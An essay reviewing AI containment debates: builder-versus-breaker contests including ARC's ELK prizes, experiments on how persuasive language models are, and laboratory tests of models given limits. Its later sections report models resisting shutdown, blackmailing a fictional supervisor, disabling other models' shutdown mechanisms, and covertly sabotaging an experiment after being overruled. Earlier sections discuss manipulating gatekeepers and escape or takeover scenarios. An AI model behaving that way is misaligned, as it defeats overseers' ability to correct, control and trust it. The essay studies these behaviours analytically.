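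## Contests of proposals and counterexamples

Outsiders can't examine the arguments that worked in the AI-box game because they are kept secret. People have also debated containment in public, by posting a proposal and asking others to find the flaw in it. The person who makes the proposal is the builder, and anyone who looks for a case where it fails is a breaker.

In the reverse challenge, a sceptic asks a pessimist to describe exactly how a contained system would get out, and then explains how the operators would prevent it.

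A builder who says that a box will hold makes a claim about everything the system inside could do, so a single counterexample refutes it. A pessimist who tells an escape story claims only that some route exists. If a sceptic blocks that route, the story fails, but other routes may exist. The pessimist therefore has the easier task both when attacking a proposal and when arguing that escape is possible, so a lot depends on what people accept as a counterexample.

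### An AI with the objective of staying inside

*AI that doesn't want to get out*, a forum post, proposes a question-answering system whose objective includes staying in its box. People fill a building with energy supplies, raw materials and disks of human knowledge, and ask the system for a cure for AIDS. It gets a week and 10,000 cubic metres of space. It may release only waste heat, and must do so evenly so that the heat can't carry a message or cause an explosion. It aims to leave the world as it would be if the system had spent the week in another universe. It writes its answer in a printed book that contains no computer code, then shuts down so that someone can collect the book.

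Commenters first objected that no system could strictly obey this isolation rule, because every object with mass pulls on every other object. One commenter added that a nuclear explosion might qualify as waste heat and radiation. The proposer had already ruled out explosions, but admitted forgetting about vibration.

The repair was a more general rule that any energy that has to escape should have the least possible effect on people, and that the system should communicate and act only through the book. This is better than a ban on vibration because it covers channels that nobody has listed. But someone has to define "the least possible effect on people", which is close to the problem the Outcome Pump's owner couldn't solve.

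Another commenter thought the system would be safe but probably wouldn't cure AIDS, and that somebody else would build an unrestricted one. Others pointed out that people would try to break into the building. A defender of the plan replied that this would be "their funeral", and expected at least a few weeks to pass before a second system appeared, which might be long enough to ask the first one how to build a safe AI. A critic answered that intruders would have all the equipment of an advanced civilisation and might learn something useful even from a failed attempt. The argument about intruders ended without a fix to the plan.

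The commenters focused on what might leak through the walls and paid much less attention to the book, although people were certain to take it outside and act on it. Instructions for making a medicine can do harm even if they contain no code.

### A box that depends on procedures

*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* (2025), a LessWrong post, proposes containing an AI system through operating procedures, without assuming anything about the system's goals. The operators would keep the system off the internet, keep its output dry and put some topics off limits. They would screen the staff who talk to it, train them to resist persuasion, have them work in shifts and give none of them the means to release it. The writer thought such serious preparation made the AI-box game largely irrelevant, and asked readers, "Where am I going wrong?"

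The post answers some objections in advance. Containment makes a system less useful, but the writer expected that a system limited to text and images could still earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to regulate AI companies anyway. A hostile system might refuse to help, but the writer argued that developers would soon redesign any system that gave only useless or dangerous answers. This reply works only if the developers can recognise a dangerous answer.

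The first commenter, apparently Turchin, had written a paper on multilevel boxing. He said that most of its ideas were unlikely to work now that so many copies of chatbots were running and anyone could download some models. He still had some hope for "landmines", secret words or puzzles that would stop an AI that found them. The proposer agreed that governments would have to regulate open models, and asked why a superintelligence would be so dangerous in a sufficiently good box. The proposer thought that even in the worst case, the box would gain valuable time. The last commenter replied only that superintelligence had no use except as a weapon against other superintelligences, because a system with an IQ of 300 could solve ageing and space exploration.

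The exchange stopped there, after three comments. Nobody had described a case in which the box failed with all its precautions in place. Turchin objected that people no longer seemed likely to use such a box, which is a serious objection to the strategy but doesn't show a flaw in the design.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano, produced the most formal version of this format. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report honestly what it knows, a problem they called ELK. Their work wasn't about containment, but a solution would also help people who guard a contained system, since they can respond only to what they find out.

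In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by what the AI predicts the vault's camera will show. A plan that ends with a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. The AI has some information about the photograph, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. The researchers therefore want to add a "reporter", a second output from the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

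The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people already know the answers, but two very different reporters would do equally well on them. The direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They disagree when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the truth. Any mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator, because it would make the same mistake.

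This was one informal round of what the report calls a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that the method might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or implausible. If that argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case, and if it fails, the builder needs a new method.

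The breaker can propose an unlikely case, as long as it doesn't contradict logic or physics. But the failure has to be clear-cut, meaning that the model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong.

Christiano and his co-authors played many rounds themselves. The table shows six, taken from their report and from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a post for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

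| Builder's method | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases that people understand | It learns to say what a person would believe |
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people and then supply the true answers | It learns to see through every trick a person could think of, but not tricks that rely on science people don't know |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | Training good enough assistants takes far more computing power than training the vault's AI |
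| Search for the best possible model of the world and have people adopt it | The best model may have no concept of a diamond or a robber |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating the AI's concepts may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that work equally well with differently built AIs | The reporter recognises its own AI and deliberately gives nonsense with any other |

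Each new method answers the previous objection or tries a different approach, and the objections become more exotic. Christiano and colleagues accepted exotic objections because they feared that a method that worked on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Researchers who work this way can consider many ideas quickly, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that they may completely miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

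### The ELK contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to act as builders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals submitted by mid-February 2022. A winning entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it, but it didn't have to solve the problem. If ARC published another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle that one too.

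*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC had also offered $50,000 for a new idea that was either promising enough or could be refuted only with another new idea, but nobody won it.

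None of the proposals solved the problem. Prizes went to entries that the judges needed an additional assumption to defeat, and they could usually supply one. For example, one proposal was to compress the AI's internal state until a known human simulator could no longer answer questions from it. A reporter that could still answer them would then have to be honest. The judges replied with a compression scheme that Astral Codex Ten calls "heroically perverse", but they weren't certain that it would defeat the proposal.

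The results also depended on the judges, partly because a proposal in ordinary language can survive or fail depending on how the person looking for a counterexample fills in the gaps. ARC had warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that it would award prizes at its discretion, and the judges later admitted to many fuzzy decisions and slightly inconsistent standards. One entrant complained that the published counterexample didn't apply to a proposal that had received an honourable mention. A judge replied that they might have misunderstood the proposal, described how it would fail on the simplest reading, and asked for a more precise version. The entrant supplied one, and they then argued about what it left unspecified.

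Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the way ARC had set up the problem. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argued that a system might suddenly become far more capable and invent concepts that its reporter couldn't interpret. A reporter that could interpret them would have to be very capable itself, and people would then need a way to keep it honest too. If he is right, ARC's game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, and a method could win every round and still fail in practice.

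### What became of the problem

In April 2022 Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a solution by a "simple trick". He put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that by October 2024 the group had given up most of the approaches in the original report and was trying to find formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The group hopes such an explanation would reveal, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

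A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which expresses strong doubts that this plan is workable. One difficulty is deciding which facts about a network need an explanation and which can be accepted without one. Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, replied in 2026 that the group now had bolder answers, which were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gave the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, the group might well find out within 6 to 12 months.

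The worst-case problem was therefore still open in August 2026. Other researchers have worked on related problems in the models that companies use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary words. A method like this could help to catch a dishonest model even if it doesn't meet ARC's standard, which requires a method to work however the model stores its knowledge.

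### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample shows that a proposal's stated conditions aren't enough, but a version with one more condition might work. In ARC's game, the breaker tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once, and the builder adds details only if that proves difficult. This saves time, but people may dismiss a family because its simplest member failed.

The rules on repairs can decide who wins, because a builder who may add a rule after every objection never has to concede, while a breaker who may declare victory after the first objection needs only one. ARC allowed any number of repairs but tested each new proposal against all the earlier counterexamples. The proposer of the AI that stays inside did something similar by looking for a general rule that covered vibration, gravity and any other possible leak. Such a rule is better than a ban on one leak, provided people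 can say what it means.

People also need to agree on how likely a counterexample has to be to count. ARC's breaker can use any possible case, which suits someone who wants a guarantee. An engineer choosing between two sandboxes needs to know which one fails less often, and a remote possibility that affects both equally doesn't help with that choice. One participant in the contest thought ranking proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of disaster would be more natural.

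Many objections to boxes also assume a superintelligent opponent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* compares this worst case to medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, where limiting the enemy's access to horses and swords would be pointless. But it argues that the worst case is far from guaranteed, and that people shouldn't dismiss containment because Yudkowsky rejected it a decade ago. A counterexample that requires a superintelligence doesn't refute the modest claim that a box would hold next year's model.

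When breakers find no counterexample, how much this supports a proposal depends on how good they are at finding flaws. Suppose that nine out of ten proposed boxes have a serious flaw, and that breakers find an existing flaw half the time. A box that survives their search then has about an 18% chance of being sound, up from 10%. If breakers find an existing flaw 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 69%. Three comments from people who didn't try very hard to break the box provide much less support than either search.

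Breakers can search in separate teams to estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and another finds 12, with 8 on both lists. The second team has found 80% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 80% of all flaws, there are 15 in total, and the teams have missed one between them. If just 2 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give 60 in total, with 40 undiscovered.

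The estimate is too optimistic if the teams think alike, because they will find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Builders may also think alike. ARC's judges were surprised by how many entries explored ideas the judges had already considered. There may be few good approaches to the problem, or the entrants may have had similar training and read the same report.

### Asking for an escape story

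Sceptics reasonably ask how an AI would escape, since operators can't repair a flaw that nobody has described. But the pessimist often doesn't know what answer the sceptic would accept. In the forum thread *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, someone who had been asked for a concrete takeover story suggested a video call instead, partly to find out what the other person found plausible. They added that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, could already list plenty of mechanisms. Such stories are easy to produce, and the disagreement is usually about whether their steps are credible.

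One solution is to accept the sceptic's limits before telling the story. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail* assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that no scientific discovery will make an AI radically more powerful, that the AI can't manipulate people better than the most skilled con artist, and that runaway self-improvement won't happen. It argues that an AI could be dangerous even so. A sceptic who still rejects the story must have some other reason for doubt, which both sides can then discuss.

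A sceptic who asks for a story of disaster may also expect it to involve a spectacular weapon, and might overlook an equally harmful story in which nothing dramatic happens. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* points out that people are wiping out chimpanzees through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, without much effort and even though killing them is illegal.

Some writers supply both the proposals and the counterexamples. In *ASI could destroy humanity*, a character called Bob suggests that people "sandbox the AI really hard". Alice replies that companies would connect such a valuable system to the internet. When Bob supposes that humanity isn't that foolish, she says the sandbox would be better than the status quo but not enough for a highly capable system. The dialogue sets out the argument conveniently, but it can include only the fixes that the writer has thought of.

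The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a much longer story in which a fictional company builds an AI called Sable. Sable escapes the company's control, acquires money, computers and human helpers, and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way events could go, and expect that a real superintelligence would do something they hadn't foreseen. That expectation is fair, but it limits what the story can prove. If showing that a step could be blocked doesn't count against the book's conclusion, the step's plausibility shouldn't count heavily in its favour.

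A detailed story about how an AI could escape is less likely to come true than it feels. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of going as told, the whole story has about an 11% chance. But the risk of escape by any route can be much higher than the risk from one story. With 20 independent routes that each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. Completely blocking one route lowers that only to 62%, while a precaution that halves the chance of every route lowers it to about 40%. Sceptics who answer stories one at a time therefore have a weaker case than those who can point to a precaution that works against most of them. No one knows how many routes there are, though, and if there were only one, blocking it would end the dispute.

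Since July 2026, pessimists have also been able to cite the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that going from a model that tries to break into Hugging Face for a reward to one that tries to take over the US government would require no conceptually surprising change. On this view, a takeover requires only the same behaviour from smarter models. A sceptic can reply that the defences would also scale up, so the dispute becomes whether the models or the defences would improve faster.

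### The chess master's moves

Many pessimists use a comparison with chess instead of describing how an AI would escape. Suppose an amateur has won every game with a favourite opening and believes it would beat Magnus Carlsen. A friend can be almost certain that Carlsen would win without being able to predict his moves. Anyone who could reliably predict them would be about as good at chess as he is. Pessimists argue that people can likewise expect a superintelligence to escape containment without being able to say how it would do so.

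The comparison shows that someone can confidently predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But the friend's confidence comes from the record of past games, which chess ratings turn into a forecast. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 2,800 therefore has an expected score of 0.999 against an amateur rated 1,600. There is no such record of superintelligences trying to escape from boxes, so the comparison can't supply a probability.

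Chess also starts from a nearly equal position, which a box is designed to avoid. *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* objected that "we control the rules", and compared containment to a game in which people have a king and three rooks while the AI has only a king. A competent amateur would win that game against any opponent, however skilled. Similarly, a child who has learned the right replies in noughts and crosses can always draw against a genius.

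The chess example is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence wins every contest. It applies to a real containment system only if the system restricts the AI as much as its designers believe. Chess players know all the legal moves, but a software flaw can let an AI do something its designers never intended to allow. People also want the AI to do useful work, so they can't restrict it as severely as a player left with only a king. Letting it run code, or following its advice without checking it, gives it more power.

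Chess players can measure how much a handicap is worth. Programmers have trained a chess engine to play without one of its knights, and its games against grandmasters are fairly even. Nobody has comparable figures for how much capability a given box can offset, although researchers could begin to collect them by putting the same models in boxes of different strictness and counting how often they escape.

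## How far AI systems can persuade people

Persuasion is one skill that an escaping system might use, and researchers have measured it. The AI-box game needed a person to play the AI because no program in 2002 could hold the conversation. Language models now can, and in several controlled experiments they changed people's minds more than skilled or well-paid human persuaders did. None of the people they persuaded was a trained gatekeeper, so the results may not apply directly to escape.

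### Debaters and fundraisers

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

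The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

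Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own conversations, but they didn't improve significantly. Slowing the AI down did much more to close the gap. It normally sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Operators could impose the same limit on a contained system. On these figures, that would reduce the system's effect by about 30%, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

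Speed probably mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This is a problem for a gatekeeper who cannot check what a system says.

The fourth experiment used real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though the sums involved were very small.

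Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that context explained much of the variation, so the AI's lead in these experiments may not hold in every setting.

### When being fooled costs money

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on people who had a financial reason to resist being misled, unlike people chatting about policy, who lose nothing by changing their minds. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone, and the rest had a partner who argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or one of 354 people who earned money whenever the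 quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the rates were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Many of those people would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did, a drop about twice as large.

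The quiz takers also learned to trust Claude less. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way.

This kind of learning seems to depend on finding out the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, and some of the assistants always argued for the wrong answer. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow such an assistant only 21% of the time, while people who never saw the answers followed it 48% of the time. A gatekeeper is mostly like the people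 who never saw the answers, because a gatekeeper who keeps a system contained never learns whether releasing it would have been safe. Operators could mix in questions whose answers they already know, but a system that recognised those questions could answer them honestly and lie on the others.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI slips its arguments into ordinary use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. One group kept the normal chatbot. The second got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government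 to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third kept the normal chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a finer, three-question scale, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely detectable. The one open conversation shifted support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

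The covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation partly because it rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument. But even among those who did, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded.

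The covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less keen to go on using it. People found the attempt to persuade them far more obvious in the open conversation, yet that conversation was about ten times as effective. Noticing that an AI is trying to persuade them therefore gives people little protection. A gatekeeper would know exactly what the system was trying to achieve, but it would be a mistake to treat that knowledge as a defence.

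Which result applies to a contained AI system depends on how people use it. If the system helps with a laboratory's daily work and occasionally hints that it deserves more access, it is in the same position as the covert chatbot. If it can argue for its release with someone whose job is to listen, its situation is closer to the open conversation.

### An engineer and a protest

People have taken an AI system's side in at least two real cases, neither of them an experiment. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that his group had been testing it for hate speech. He published transcripts of its conversations, and Google put him on leave. Lemoine then said that LaMDA had asked him to find it an attorney and that he had introduced them (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects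 the record*). Google dismissed him that July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies (Red Herring, 2022, *Google Fires Engineer Who Claimed Artificial Intelligence Technology was Sentient*).

This is a fairly close real-life parallel to a gatekeeper changing sides. Lemoine's job was to examine the system, and by his employer's account he broke company rules after becoming convinced of the system's claims. But only the transcripts got out, and his belief didn't give him the power to release LaMDA. The case also can't show how often this happens, since colleagues who tested the same chatbot and remained unconvinced didn't make the news. There is also no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan, and Lemoine may have mostly persuaded himself.

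In the other case, customers protested after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) said some of these users had needed more time to switch and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). More than a third of the posts called the chatbot more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model users mourn loss of their romantic companion*.

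One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) saw this attachment as a safety concern, because it can lead users to oppose a model's withdrawal. The protest did get OpenAI to reverse its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, without anyone persuading a gatekeeper. But customers often want a discontinued product back, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o encouraged the protest. The posts Lai studied all carried the campaign's hashtag, so they don't represent ordinary users. OpenAI also kept control of the model, and retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

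### How a gatekeeper differs from a survey participant

| | People in the experiments | A laboratory's gatekeeper | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Free to choose whatever seemed best | Has a rule against release | Gatekeeper |
| Stakes | An opinion, a quiz payment or £1 | Possibly a catastrophe | Gatekeeper, unless the system can offer something as large |
| Company | Usually alone with the persuader | Can ask colleagues | Gatekeeper |
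| Leaving | Had agreed to take part, usually for pay | Can end the conversation at any time | Gatekeeper |
| Duration | Usually minutes | Possibly months | System |
| Persuader | A current model or a person | Possibly a much more capable system | System |

The most important difference may be that a gatekeeper can follow a rule never to release the system. The experiments measured what people believed or preferred, so an argument succeeded if it convinced them, but a gatekeeper can accept an argument and still refuse to act on it. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* planned to answer every offer by saying that it might be true and adding, "I won't let you out either way". None of these experiments tested how well people keep to such a rule. A gatekeeper would also have to resist the system's best argument, which is presumably that this case is an exception.

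The right to wait gives a gatekeeper limited protection, because persuasion can last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot speak favourably of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. A gatekeeper who waits overnight may therefore still be persuaded. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. A compulsory delay of several months would probably work better, if the system couldn't keep arguing in the meantime.

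Laboratories can also choose gatekeepers who are harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were best at resisting persuasion, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with its success. But the study tested persuasion about the answers to reasoning questions, and someone who enjoys a difficult argument might also be more willing to listen to one for releasing an AI system.

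The experiments also differ from an escape on the system's side, because the researchers told the models to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for undermining human control. Such requests had almost never been refused before, and the two models still complied with most of them. Persuasion experiments don't measure whether a model would make such an argument without being asked, which depends on its objective.

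### A direct test

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to testing the claim. In the study, 120 people made decisions after talking to an AI, which sometimes had a hidden goal. In one task, a coding assistant that was supposed to help build a website tried to get access to all the user's personal files. When the AI had a hidden goal, it achieved that goal 65.4% of the time across four tasks. Nobody made the decisions without an AI's advice, so it isn't clear how many people would have made the same choices anyway.

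When a second AI watched the conversation and privately advised the person, the success rate fell to 30.4%, even though the adviser was the weaker of the two models. This result is encouraging for gatekeepers who have help, but the adviser also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The participants also had no training and no rule against granting access, and little depended on their decisions.

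Wachowiak and colleagues also wrote a scenario in which a sandboxed AI tries to persuade its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access, but they ran it only with another AI as the operator. In the tasks they gave to both people and AI models, the models were harder to manipulate, and no single model predicted people's decisions well. The scenario's results are therefore weak evidence of how a human operator would respond.

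A direct test would put an AI system in the AI's role and a trained person in the gatekeeper's. The gatekeepers would have a written rule against release and would lose a substantial sum if they broke it. They could leave, take days to decide and consult colleagues. Some would face a skilled human persuader instead, to show whether the AI was more persuasive, and others would have to decide alone, to show how much consulting colleagues helps. With about 140 gatekeepers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between release rates of 5% and 15%. Recruiting that many people is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more.

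Making the danger feel real would be harder, a problem the AI-box game also had. Companies address a similar problem by sending staff fake phishing emails without warning. A laboratory could do the same by having a model ask an employee for a forbidden permission, after ensuring that granting it would have no effect.

Neither kind of experiment appears to have been published. The existing studies give good reason to expect an AI to do better than a human player against the same gatekeeper, at least when it can write quickly and at length. They don't measure how often a gatekeeper with a rule, an adviser and a way out of the room would give in.

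## Laboratory tests of models given limits

Researchers have also tested AI models directly, by giving a model a task and a limit and recording whether it kept to the limit. Such tests can address whether a system can cross a limit, whether it does so without being asked, and whether it does so when someone has forbidden it. A system that can cross a limit may never have tried, and one that often crosses it unasked may stop when told not to. Containment is at risk only from a system that has both the ability and the inclination to escape.

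### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep AI under control, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that asking for the next problem would cause the model to be shut down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

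When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they specified that shutdown took priority over its current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad doubts that these results reveal much about catastrophic risk. Staying switched on did no harm in the test, the researchers used only one task, and most of the resistance that continued despite the instruction came from a single model. Clearer wording also reduced resistance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test, telling three models that shutdown took priority and explaining how to carry it out. None of them resisted, in 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 each of o3 and o4-mini, even when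 the team said it would wipe them and install a more capable system. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

The DeepMind team concluded that the models were probably trying to finish their task, and that the test was poor evidence of a drive to survive. When the shutdown came after the task instead of during it, every model complied. Palisade's researchers also think the models resisted mainly to finish the task, so the two groups disagree more about how easily instructions can remove the behaviour than about the motive.

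Persistence on a task is reassuring only if operators can always word an instruction that overrides it. Someone trying to stop a system in an emergency would get little comfort from knowing that it was only completing its task. The sub-goal argument also predicts this persistence.

Companies have since replaced the models in those tests. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported resistance from a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions reduced this resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. Computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested seven newer models, Kahn (2026) reported that April in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when alone, but in 31% when another model was present.

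That study mainly tested whether models would protect each other. Each model had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. In 99.7% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

Persistence on the assigned task doesn't explain this, because protecting the other model interfered with the task. The prompts didn't mention protecting anyone or stress the importance of the work. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the team didn't know the cause. Possible causes include role-playing, patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

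### The simulated workplace

Anthropic's best-known test of 2025 gave models access to the email of a fictional company. From the emails, a model could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The researchers recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail the supervisor. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

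Critics objected that researchers had set out to find bad behaviour, and that a model might misbehave in an odd scenario because it was confused. Anthropic accepted part of this criticism and described one version of the test, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, as "extremely contrived". A contrived test can still show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in practice.

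The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for a way to tell confusion from the pursuit of a goal in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, published in April 2026. Researchers independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated settings, in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. Six features, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six, such as the date or an explicit instruction not to misbehave, don't change what such a system stands to gain. Each group accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour, though a different choice of features might have produced a different split.

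A conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5. That would raise a 2% rate to about 3%, or a 50% rate to 60%. Confusion therefore doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, at least in these settings. AISI couldn't tell whether the models were pursuing goals of their own or the conflict just drew their attention to the chance to misbehave.

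The study also doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which businesses hardly ever include in their prompts.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes blackmail as one of several problems that surfaced while Anthropic was training its Claude 4 models. Anthropic then changed its safety training, and according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. This is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new test would be, because Anthropic had worked to pass this one.

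Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models in new scenarios, with 20 runs per model. In one, an AI agent had objected on ethical grounds to an experiment on another model, and the project's leader had told it the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs. Many of those ten models blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

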